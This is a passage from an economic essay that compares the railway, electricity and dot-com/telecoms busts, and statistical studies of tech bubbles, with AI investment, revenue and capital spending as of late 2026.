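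Electricity is therefore a closer parallel to AI than the railways are, at least on technical progress. Utilities got better generators mainly by ordering new ones, so a halt in orders also slowed the spread of better designs. American railroads, by contrast, could replace iron rails with steel as the old ones wore out, even while adding little new track.

### Where investment halved, did use fall?

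Investment fell by well over half in all three busts, but use did not fall by anything like as much.

| | British railways | American railroads | American electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly investment | 78%, 1847–52 | 78% (miles built), 1872–75 | More than 80%, 1930–33 |
| Time for investment to regain its peak | More than 13 years | 9 years | More than 15 years |
| Fall in share prices | 66%, 1845–50 | Nearly half, 1873–77 (mostly railroads) | Nearly 90%, 1929–32 |
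| Use | Revenue rose every year to 1857 | Freight nearly tripled, 1870–80 | Output fell 14% by 1932 and recovered by 1935 |

Britain's bust of the late 1830s fits the same pattern. By Odlyzko's figures, railway investment fell by 56% between 1839 and 1843 while the miles of railway open doubled. The bust was much shorter, because the next mania began within two years.

Electricity is the only case with a clear fall in use, and output stayed below its 1929 level for five years. A strict reading of the definition of an AI winter might cover this, since investment collapsed and use shrank for years. But the case fits poorly, because the average connected household used more electricity at the end of the slump than before it, and the fall was caused by the deepest depression in American history. It is still a useful warning that a bust that brings down the whole economy can cut the use of even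 a well-established technology, though a financial bust in one industry may not affect its customers.

Growth in use also doesn't show that the busts were harmless. Britain's economy began a long expansion around 1850, and America's population grew by about a quarter in the 1870s, so railways would have gained traffic in almost any circumstances. They might have gained more without the busts. Freight figures don't include the goods that Americans would have shipped if a railroad they wanted in 1875 had been built then instead of in 1882.

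Prices may also have mattered. Competing railroads cut their freight rates, so customers benefited from the excess track that ruined the investors. Customers could benefit in the same way from excess capacity in another technology if several suppliers compete. But if suppliers were losing money on every sale, a new owner could not keep prices low even after buying the equipment cheaply.

### Track and power stations last for decades

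Railways could survive years of low investment because most of the money had gone into things that wear out slowly. Galton estimated that about 66% of construction spending went to works such as embankments, bridges, tunnels and track, 18% to land, 10% to locomotives and carriages, and 6% to legal and parliamentary costs. Land does not wear out, and many of the embankments and tunnels are still in use. Rails did need replacing, but maintaining the whole line took only about 16% of running costs, or roughly 8% of revenue. A railway with poor returns could usually afford that from its ticket sales.

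Power stations wear out sooner than tunnels, but a steam station built in the 1920s could usually run for 30 years or more, and a hydroelectric dam for much longer. A utility that stopped building in 1931 still had most of its capacity in 1940. The equipment also kept its value for buyers. When a holding company failed, its creditors argued over local utilities that were still earning money, so none of them would have gained from closing one.

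AI chips last for years rather than decades, so a halt in AI investment would shrink the stock of working equipment much sooner than halts in railway or electricity investment did.

A better technology can make even long-lasting infrastructure obsolete. Canals were at least as durable as railways, but EconoFact notes that railways made many of the canals built in the first half of the nineteenth century redundant.

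## The dot-com and telecoms bust

The internet bust that began in 2000 was two busts, one among dot-coms and one among telecoms carriers. Dot-coms, young companies that sold goods, advertising or services online, had raised most of their money by selling shares, and few made a profit. Carriers, which ran phone and data networks, had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Unlike the dot-coms, which left little that anyone could use, the carriers left networks behind when they failed, much as bankrupt railroads had. The carriers' suppliers also kept figures on research, so this bust offers better evidence than the railways on whether a collapse in investment slows a technology.

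### Companies without profits

*Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) describes some of the best-known failures. Shares in TheGlobe.com, an early social website, rose 606% on their first day of trading. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days and then went bankrupt. Smith blames the crash partly on the Federal Reserve, which raised its main interest rate from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% by May 2000, so investors could earn more from safe bonds.

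A company that loses money depends on raising more. Amazon was unprofitable when it sold nearly €700 million of bonds in February 2000, a few weeks before the market began to fall, and it might well have failed without that money. Its share price fell by more than 90%, but its annual sales grew from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $6.9 billion in 2004.

The Nasdaq index fell 78%, from a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, and did not regain its old high until April 2015. The index included WorldCom, a large carrier, and Cisco, which made network equipment, so its fall reflects the telecoms bust as well as the dot-com bust.

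### The traffic myth

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local phone markets to competition, while engineers were finding ways to send far more data through each fibre. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that these changes set off the carriers' boom and made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Employment in American telecoms grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001 (Carbone, 2006, *Cutting the cord*).

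Executives, officials and investors repeated the particularly damaging claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which means growing about 12.5-fold a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that American traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and that from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. Over four years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every hundred days multiplies it by about 25,000.

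Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's laboratories, pointed out that simple arithmetic should have exposed the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

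The claim about worldwide demand seems to have grown out of a narrower one about how fast a single company was adding capacity. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published it as an estimate by UUNet, WorldCom's internet business. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network operators, traced the department's reference to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNet's Mike O'Dell. But in another message Odlyzko noted that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly spoken of capacity, not traffic, and only of UUNet's own network.

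Others repeated the claim. Reed Hundt, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, who ran the carrier Level 3, told analysts in 2000 that such growth meant the country's fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years.

Most carriers kept their traffic figures private, so Odlyzko estimated the national total partly from indirect evidence, but some networks did publish measurements. On the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew by 165%. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, after a period of severe congestion, traffic grew faster than usual only briefly, so the added capacity did not create the demand to fill it, at least not quickly.

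### Too much fibre

Carriers that believed the hundred-day figure had good reason to build quickly, and they also built alongside each other. A consultant told Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that in Washington each company laid its fibre next to fibre another had buried the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

According to Smith, carriers laid more than 80 million miles of fibre across the United States, and 85–95% of what they had laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. These percentages overstate the money wasted. Digging the trench costs much more than adding strands to the cable, so a sensible carrier lays more fibre than it needs.

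Technical progress made the glut worse. Engineers learned to send dozens of beams of light through a fibre instead of one, each in a different colour and carrying its own data. A carrier could then multiply the capacity of fibre it already owned by changing the equipment at either end, which added supply on top of all the new cable. Demand was doubling every year, but carriers had planned for much faster growth, and Smith writes that the demand they expected "never materialized".

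### Suppliers who lent to their customers

Many new carriers could not borrow enough from banks to buy their equipment, so the manufacturers lent them the money, a practice called vendor finance. A manufacturer might lend a start-up $100 million, which the start-up would spend on the manufacturer's products, and the manufacturer would report $100 million of sales. A banker quoted in GlobalCapital's *Vendors Escaping Bludgeoned Leap Paper* described the trade this way: "They gave them equipment and they got paper." If the start-up then failed, the manufacturer was left with an unpaid loan and some used equipment, having already paid its own workers and suppliers. Other failed carriers were likely to be selling similar equipment at the same time.

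Lucent, which had been AT&T's manufacturing business, lent the most. It had committed $7.2 billion to customers as of March 2000, about 19% of a year's sales, according to *CFO*. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* puts the total at $8.1 billion when the boom ended. Estimates vary partly because some count all the credit a manufacturer had promised and others count only what customers had borrowed. Nortel, a Canadian company that made optical equipment, had $4.1 billion in commitments at the end of 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

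Martina Hund-Mejean, who came to repair Lucent's finances, found that salespeople had overridden doubts about customers' credit to keep revenue growing as fast as Wall Street liked (Treasury & Risk, 2002). Lucent used $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000. By February 2001 it was in tense talks with its banks over $4.5 billion of new credit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*.

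Some of the loans were nearly worthless within months. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. That December, the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Winstar, which offered high-speed internet connections, missed about $75 million of interest payments in April 2001 and filed for bankruptcy. It also sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken a supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Nortel's *Form 10-K* reported a bad-debt expense of $1.79 billion for 2001, more than half of what the company spent on research that year.

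In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Chi Onwurah, now a Labour member of the British Parliament, describes her time as an engineer at a company that made boxes for increasing the capacity of high-speed internet connections. She recalls that it often gave customers the money to buy the boxes, a practice known as vendor finance. The company's presentation to investors showed the mountains of the California gold rush, with advice to sell shovels instead of panning for gold. American Express suspended the staff's company credit cards some months before the firm filed for bankruptcy, and she lost her job and her American visa.

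This is one engineer's testimony, written about 25 years later to warn of similar arrangements in AI. She does not name her employer or give amounts, but her story fits the manufacturers' own accounts and suggests that smaller suppliers were lending to their customers too.

### The carriers run out of money

The telecoms industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). Lenders stopped refinancing it when carriers could not earn enough to pay the interest. Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea and land cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its managers had fraudulently recorded ordinary running costs as capital spending to inflate reported profits.

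The table compares American carriers' capital spending, from *U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018* (Brogan, 2019), with Cisco's estimates of world internet traffic, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic* article. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Year | US carriers' capital spending ($ billion) | World internet traffic (petabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | 1.9 |
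| 1997 | 65.0 | 5.4 |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 12 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 28 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 84 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 197 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 405 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 784 |
| 2004 | 57.5 | 1,477 |

Carriers' spending fell by only 6% in 2001, the first full year after the Nasdaq's peak, then by 35% in 2002. By 2003 it was 52% below its peak. Carriers cut faster than the British railway companies, which had half-finished lines and took five years after share prices peaked to make a similar cut. WorldCom's false accounts may have inflated the 2001 spending figure by about $3 billion, too little to change this pattern.

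Even without adjusting for inflation, carriers' spending had not returned to its 2000 level by 2024. USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) shows a later high of $102.4 billion in 2022, and its *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024. Brogan works for USTelecom, the carriers' trade association, which compiles the figures from company accounts.

The bankrupt networks mostly kept running. American bankruptcy law let Global Crossing and WorldCom keep operating while they renegotiated their debts. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million in 2003, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost to build. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI, and Verizon later bought it.

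### Traffic, users and prices

World internet traffic grew more than 17-fold between 2000 and 2004, while carriers halved their investment. Traffic also grew in the United States, though more slowly. Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* estimated that traffic on the American backbone (the main long-distance links) was 20,000–35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and twice that a year later. His 2003 paper *Internet Traffic Growth* found that it was still close to doubling every year.

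The number of internet users worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to 900 million in 2004. Online retail sales in the United States rose from about $28 billion to about $70 billion. Keefe (2004) counted 284 million phone and data lines in 1998 and 448 million in 2003, with most of the growth in mobile phones and data circuits.

Falling prices limited carriers' revenue. William Norton, who collected prices from network operators, estimated that an American network buying internet capacity wholesale paid about $675 a month for each megabit per second in 2000 and about $90 in 2004. If traffic rose 16-fold while the price fell by 87%, revenue from selling capacity would have only about doubled in four years, and more carriers were sharing it. A carrier that had borrowed on the expectation of 12-fold growth every year could not survive on so little revenue growth.

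American carriers' total revenue hardly changed, from $292.8 billion in 2000 to $291.7 billion in 2004, according to *Telecommunications Industry*, a US Census Bureau table. Their suppliers did much worse because they depended on how much carriers spent each year on new equipment, not on how much customers used the old. Lucent's revenue fell 69% between 1999 and 2002, according to the investor Tunguz, although Lucent also spun off two businesses in that time. Keefe estimates that carriers and manufacturers together cut 401,900 jobs between December 2000 and December 2003.

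These figures show that internet use kept growing after investment collapsed. The 2001 recession was mild, however, so the bust does not show how a young technology would fare in a slump as deep as the one that reduced electricity use in the 1930s.

### Did the technology stop improving?

Accounts of the dot-com crash usually end with cheap fibre and the companies that later used it, such as YouTube. They rarely cover what happened to the engineers who had been improving fibre.

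The bust hit Nortel's research budget hard. The company spent C$6.07 billion (about US$4 billion) on research and development in 2000, 39% more than in 1999, according to Research Money's *Nortel Networks R&D breaks Cdn$6 billion*. Its 2003 annual report gives US$3.1 billion for 2001, US$2.1 billion for 2002 and just under US$2.0 billion for 2003. The accounts may not be fully comparable, but research spending seems to have halved in three years. Nortel attributed the cuts mainly to layoffs and less business.

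Nortel protected research more than other spending. Its research spending fell more slowly than its revenue, rising from 13.2% of revenue in 2000 to 19.2% in 2003, according to IT World Canada (2005). Nortel still employed about 13,600 full-time research staff, according to its 2003 report.

But Nortel also changed what its researchers worked on. MacKinnon, Chapman and Mouftah (2015) found in *Nortel Technology Lens* that the company had traditionally spent 15–20% of its research money on future technologies, and that this share fell to less than 9% as managers favoured improvements to ageing products. Those shares amount to $600–800 million of a $4 billion budget and less than $180 million of a $2 billion budget. If the lower share already applied in 2003, Nortel had cut its spending on future technologies by at least 70%, while its total research budget had fallen by half.

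Nortel's managers had started to move away from speculative products in the mid-1990s, so the bust was not the only cause. Nor was it the only cause of the wider decline in American telecoms research. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) found that support for long-term work had fallen in recent years, but its account begins in 1984, when the break-up of the Bell System ended the dominance of Bell's laboratories. Noam, who looked mainly at the bust, wrote that telecoms research "withered".

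The most direct measure of progress is how fast engineers have managed to send data through a single fibre in the laboratory. Several teams reached about 1 terabit per second in 1996, and the Japanese company NEC reached 10.9 in 2001, an increase of about 60% a year. The next clear record came in 2006, when NTT, also Japanese, reached 14, so growth had averaged only about 5% a year for more than five years. Improvement then resumed at nearly the old pace, and NEC passed 100 terabits per second in 2011.

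By the definition used here for AI, this was a plateau, since internet use kept growing.

Money was probably only part of the reason. By 2001 engineers had filled nearly all the wavelengths of light that their amplifiers could strengthen, so they could not keep adding beams. To go further they had to pack more data into each beam, and the best way to do that needed very fast digital chips that did not yet exist. Even with unlimited funding, laboratories would have had to wait for some of these chips. Carriers with unused fibre also had little reason to pay for higher capacity, much as American utilities with idle power stations had not ordered larger generators. These causes are hard to separate because the physical limit, the research cuts and the collapse in demand came at about the same time.

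Nortel was a leader in the technology that ended the pause. In 2008 it began selling equipment that used the new chips to recover more data from each beam. When it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009, it still led the world in long-distance optical transmission, according to MacKinnon and colleagues, and competitors bought that business and did well with it. A company could therefore lose half its research budget and then fail without its knowledge being lost, provided that another company bought its laboratory.

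Internet users barely noticed the pause in records. Carriers could add capacity by putting unused fiber strands into service, so the technology of 2001 was good enough for years of rapid growth. AI developers have less room to grow with existing technology, because at some point harder tasks require a better model.

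## Statistics on many technology booms

Railways, electricity and the internet became the standard precedents for AI partly because their busts were spectacular. Several groups of researchers have collected larger samples, including booms that ended quietly and technologies that never boomed. They mostly measured share prices, so their results are much more useful for estimating the chance of a financial bust than the chance of a winter or a plateau.

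### Why some technologies have no bubble

In their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland examined 58 technologies, going back to the nineteenth century, to find what distinguished those that attracted a speculative bubble from those that did not. Aircraft and broadcast radio had bubbles, while lasers and FM radio became successful products without one.

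Goldfarb and Kirsch link bubbles to four conditions: uncertainty about who will make money from the technology and how, a supply of "pure plays" (companies that depend almost entirely on the technology), inexperienced investors buying shares, and a technology that makes a good story. Pure plays matter because investors can't easily bet on an invention developed by one division of a conglomerate. Goldfarb and Kirsch use these conditions to score technologies from 0 to 8, and Goldfarb gave AI an 8 in a 2025 interview with Wired.

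The score may look better at predicting bubbles than it is. Anyone who rates the excitement around radio in the 1920s already knows that radio shares crashed, and a crash leaves behind more newspaper stories about reckless beginners than a quiet success does.

This kind of research is also of little use for understanding the AI funding cuts of the 1970s. AI was uncertain and made an excellent story, but the public could buy hardly any shares in it. DARPA and the Science Research Council could withdraw their money without moving a share price, so a sample of stock market bubbles omits that downturn.

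### How often booms end in a bust

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, of which 37, or 73%, led to bubbles in the shares of the companies behind them. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, published by *Deeplearning.ai*, gives the same figures. More radical innovations had larger bubbles. But the companies' shares still did unusually well from the start of the bubble to its end, so a "bubble" in this count did not always ruin investors who held on.

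*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, November 2026) gives a much larger count. Gildea reviewed nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, including the booms in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

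Only about a quarter of the 800 technologies had a building boom, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. A technology picked at random therefore had about a 19% chance of having a boom and then a bust. AI has reached the building stage, so the three-in-four figure is the relevant one.

Warren and Gildea don't say how large a fall counts as a bust, and a lower threshold would produce a higher rate of busts. Half of their busts were falls of less than 58%. Most of the famous busts were deeper, with falls of 66% for British railway shares, 78% for the Nasdaq in the dot-com crash and nearly 90% for American utilities. A repeat of the dot-com crash in AI would therefore be worse than the typical bust.

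Many of the two hundred booms were also not independent, so they provide less evidence than two hundred separate cases would. The 1929 crash hit radio, aviation, car and electricity shares together, and a researcher counting by technology could record it as four busts.

AI resembles the past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies devoted to it, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for construction. Warren and Gildea say that companies in past busts built before they had paying customers, but they estimate that AI infrastructure already earns more than the yearly cost of the data centres in service. If a lack of customers caused most of the busts, the three-in-four rate is too high for AI. Warren and Gildea don't give separate rates for booms with and without customers, so we can't tell how much lower it should be.

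### Steep price rises

*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, selects booms by price rises instead of by technology, which removes much of the hindsight. It identifies 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases (53%), the industry crashed, defined as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

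The chance of a crash depended heavily on how steep the rise had been. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about 20% of the time, and those that had beaten it by 150 points crashed about 80% of the time. Because the count includes only crashes within a time limit, it is more useful for forecasting the late 2020s than a count of booms that eventually went bust. But it covers every kind of industry, including many with no new technology.

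The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that investors can spot bubbles in advance, and the results partly support him. As Wang and Chen summarise them, steep rises predict more crashes but not necessarily lower average returns, because the industries that escaped a crash did well enough to make up for the others. Before they crashed, the other industries rose by another 30% on average and peaked about six months after they had met the test.

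### Nineteen technologies after takeoff

Deutsche Bank's research institute compared AI with 18 other technologies from the past two centuries, including railways, the telegraph, aviation and smartphones. Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026) reports that the researchers used AI tools to date each technology's phases and to analyse thousands of listed companies. They started each technology's timeline at its "takeoff", which newmoney's *Deutsche Bank* describes as the point when the market notices a likely commercial turning point. For AI they chose the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

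The researchers found that the median share linked to a new technology did not beat the market in the first ten years after takeoff. Shares in physical technologies from before the Second World War did especially badly. Shares in seven computing technologies, from mainframes to smartphones, did much better. They typically beat the market by 10–28% in each of the first five years, peaked relative to it after 5.42 years, and had lost half of their relative gains by year ten.

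This pattern is milder than a bust. A group of shares that doubled relative to the market and then lost half of that gain would still be 50% ahead of the market. But the typical path could hide a severe fall, since the internet is one of the seven.

AI shares beat the market by 52.5%, 24.2% and 28% in their first three years, then lagged it by 19.3% in the fourth, returning close to the average path. A peak at 5.42 years would fall in the spring of 2028, but seven cases, several of them from the same 1990s boom, cannot support a date that exact. The 2026 high may turn out to have been the peak.

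The same figures allow a rough comparison with the industries that Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied. AI's lead over the market in its first two years was between 75 and 90 percentage points, which would put the chance of a crash in the following two years between 20% and 53%. During the second two-year period, which ended in November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 40% from their peak, though the group as a whole may not have fallen that far.

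Deutsche Bank also lists five warning signs that came before past peaks. Minfin's *Deutsche Bank назвав три сигнали піку ринку ШІ* (2026) gives the thresholds. The fifth uses the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Met for AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast price rise | Shares double within two years | Yes |
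| Lead over the market | At least 50 percentage points in two years | Yes |
| Concentration | An index weighted by company size beats an equally weighted one by 25% or more | Yes, according to Minfin |
| New listings | The number of listed companies doubles in three years | No |
| High valuation | CAPE more than 50% above its 20-year average | Yes, according to newmoney |

Every account says AI has met three of the five signs, but they disagree about the third. iProUP's *Deutsche Bank alertó por las acciones de IA* also lists valuation, so that seems more likely to be the third sign. Large falls were more common when more signs appeared together, but Deutsche Bank treats the signs as evidence of vulnerability and doesn't use them to predict when a crash will happen.

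AI's share of the stock market is the study's most worrying statistic for the wider economy. AI-linked companies made up about 37% of the value of the 100 largest American companies in 2025 and still make up about 30%. Railways had a larger share, with transport companies reaching nearly 80% of a much smaller market, but every other technology in the sample fell short of AI's share by almost 20 percentage points or more. A fall in AI stocks could therefore do more damage outside the industry than the dot-com crash did.

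### Testing AI share prices for a bubble

Economists can also test today's prices directly. The most widely used method, which Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015, looks for explosive growth. In simplified form:

next price = k × current price + random change

If k is 1, the price moves at random. If k is above 1, each rise tends to produce a larger one, and the test detects a bubble. Running the test over many overlapping periods shows roughly when the bubble began and ended. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies it to house prices.

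Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, argue that a new technology can produce the same pattern without any speculation. In their model, a share's justified price depends on its current dividend and on a term T for the extra dividend growth that the technology will bring, with prices and dividends measured in logarithms:

T = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

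Here δ₁ is the extra growth expected next year, δ₂ the extra growth the year after, and so on. The extra growth rises while companies adopt the technology and then fades. The discount factor ρ, about 0.97 a year for American shares, gives later years less weight. Before any extra growth arrives, T increases by a factor of 1/ρ each year, or about 3%, because the benefits are a year closer. In the same model, investors expect a pure bubble to grow by exactly that factor, so they cannot tell from the price alone whether they are paying for future growth or a bubble.

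The team then simulated share prices that included a new technology but no bubble. A sound test would have wrongly detected a bubble in 5% of the samples. The standard test did so in 93% when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how share prices had moved with productivity, IT investment and patents before each boom. They then subtracted the part of the price that these measures could explain and tested the rest for bubbles. For the Nasdaq, the standard test had found bubbles in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After the correction, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. They found no bubble in the index of AI shares from 2020 to 2025, although some signs of one remained for Tesla and Apple.

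The dot-com result is fairly convincing because the correction makes a bubble harder to find. But the corrected signal would have given little warning. It began about three months before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, when carriers had already been overbuilding their networks for years.

The finding for AI is weaker. A stock market boom raises patenting and investment in technology, so subtracting their effect can remove part of a real bubble. This is a serious problem when the investment includes the data centres that sceptics consider excessive. Chen's team say their result does not rule out a bubble, and they found an unstable relationship between prices and the technology measures in both periods. Their data also end before the falls of 2026.

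Amundi, a large European asset manager, reached a similar result in April 2026 with a different method. According to Wade's *The AI Installation Bubble*, Amundi tested the ratio of share prices to profits and found none of the explosive growth of 1997–2000. The ratio for AI shares fell between 2023 and 2025 because profits grew faster than prices.

Deutsche Bank's valuation measure can look alarming even when a ratio based on current profits does not, because it averages ten years of profits and so makes a company with fast-growing earnings look expensive. The ratio based on current profits is the better guide if those profits last. Chip makers' profits come from other companies' capital spending, and Lucent's sales also looked healthy until telecom carriers stopped ordering.

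Wang and Chen prefer to judge each part of the industry separately. They see bubble-like pricing in privately held model developers, thinly profitable app makers and speculative data centre projects, but real revenue at the largest listed suppliers. Their empirical design is only illustrative, so this conclusion is a judgement from existing evidence, not a test result. It fits the dot-com boom, which included both Pets.com, which failed, and Amazon, which survived.

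Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, compared scientific citation networks and market data from 1994–2001 with those from 2017–2024. The dot-com patterns did not carry over to AI, and the authors conclude that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. This result shows the limits of a model trained on a single bust.

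### What share prices leave out

A researcher counting share-price busts would probably group railways, electric utilities and telecoms carriers together, although use clearly fell only in electricity. None of the large counts tracks passengers, power or data traffic after the peak, or how quickly engineers improved the technology. This is partly because of the studies' audiences. Gildea's work appears in a publication for professionals who follow the AI economy, and Deutsche Bank advises investors, who care mainly about returns.

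Missing cases can distort these statistics in either direction. Historians write more about booms that crashed, so busts may look more common than they were. Deutsche Bank's list includes only technologies that became important and leaves out those that attracted investment and then disappeared, so its average returns look better than investors at the time could have expected.

Despite these differences, at least half of the steep technology booms in each count ended in a bust. The rate was 53% within two years for industries whose shares had doubled and far outperformed the market, and about 75%, with no time limit, for booms that needed heavy construction. Private investors now pay for most AI development, so a winter without a financial bust seems very unlikely, and the bust rate is roughly the upper limit on the chance of a winter. The use of technologies after past busts suggests that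 the actual chance is well below that limit.

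## Revenue, spending and debt in AI at the end of 2026

Companies in past busts usually built before they had paying customers, and Warren and Gildea think AI companies have so far avoided this. Their claim became easier to check in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public and had to publish its accounts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). American rules require the yearly accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the quarterly ones, so the 2026 figures have probably had less scrutiny. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published no accounts. Its figures come from journalists who spoke to investors or saw documents, and the company has not publicly confirmed them.

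| $ billion | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | about 6.7 | −10.1 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | about 10 | −10.9 |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. Anthropic's numbers come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI's come from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw (Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). OpenAI's third-quarter loss would rise to about $13.5 billion if it included the shares OpenAI gives its staff. The two companies count revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain.

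Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, most of which was not cash spending. It had sold notes that holders could convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

By the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

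Many of these customers could leave quickly. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Anthropic would find it harder to get out of its own commitments to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That total is up from $518 billion in a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year.

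OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information (summarised in Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The same report puts its revenue at $35 billion in 2026 and forecasts $105 billion for 2027. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about these figures (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026).

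OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is an even less reliable guide. In October OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own much of the computing capacity that AI developers rent, and they use a great deal of it themselves. The 2026 guidance in the table comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The quarterly figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

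| $ billion | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Capital spending, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | more than 50 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 35 | −2.1 |
| Total | 720–740 | about 207 | about −26 |

Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the third-quarter total was more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and AI explains most of the increase. None of the companies had cut its plans much by the end of October. Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

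Guidance for 2027 was still only qualitative in late October, so the totals are analysts' estimates. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than the cash from their operations, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, also expects more than $1 trillion, but after the November elections he moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027.

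SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, budgeted $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027 to expand the Colossus data centres in Tennessee. Its rockets and satellites are likely to earn far less than that, so most of the money would have to come from investors and lenders.

### Cash, bonds and leases

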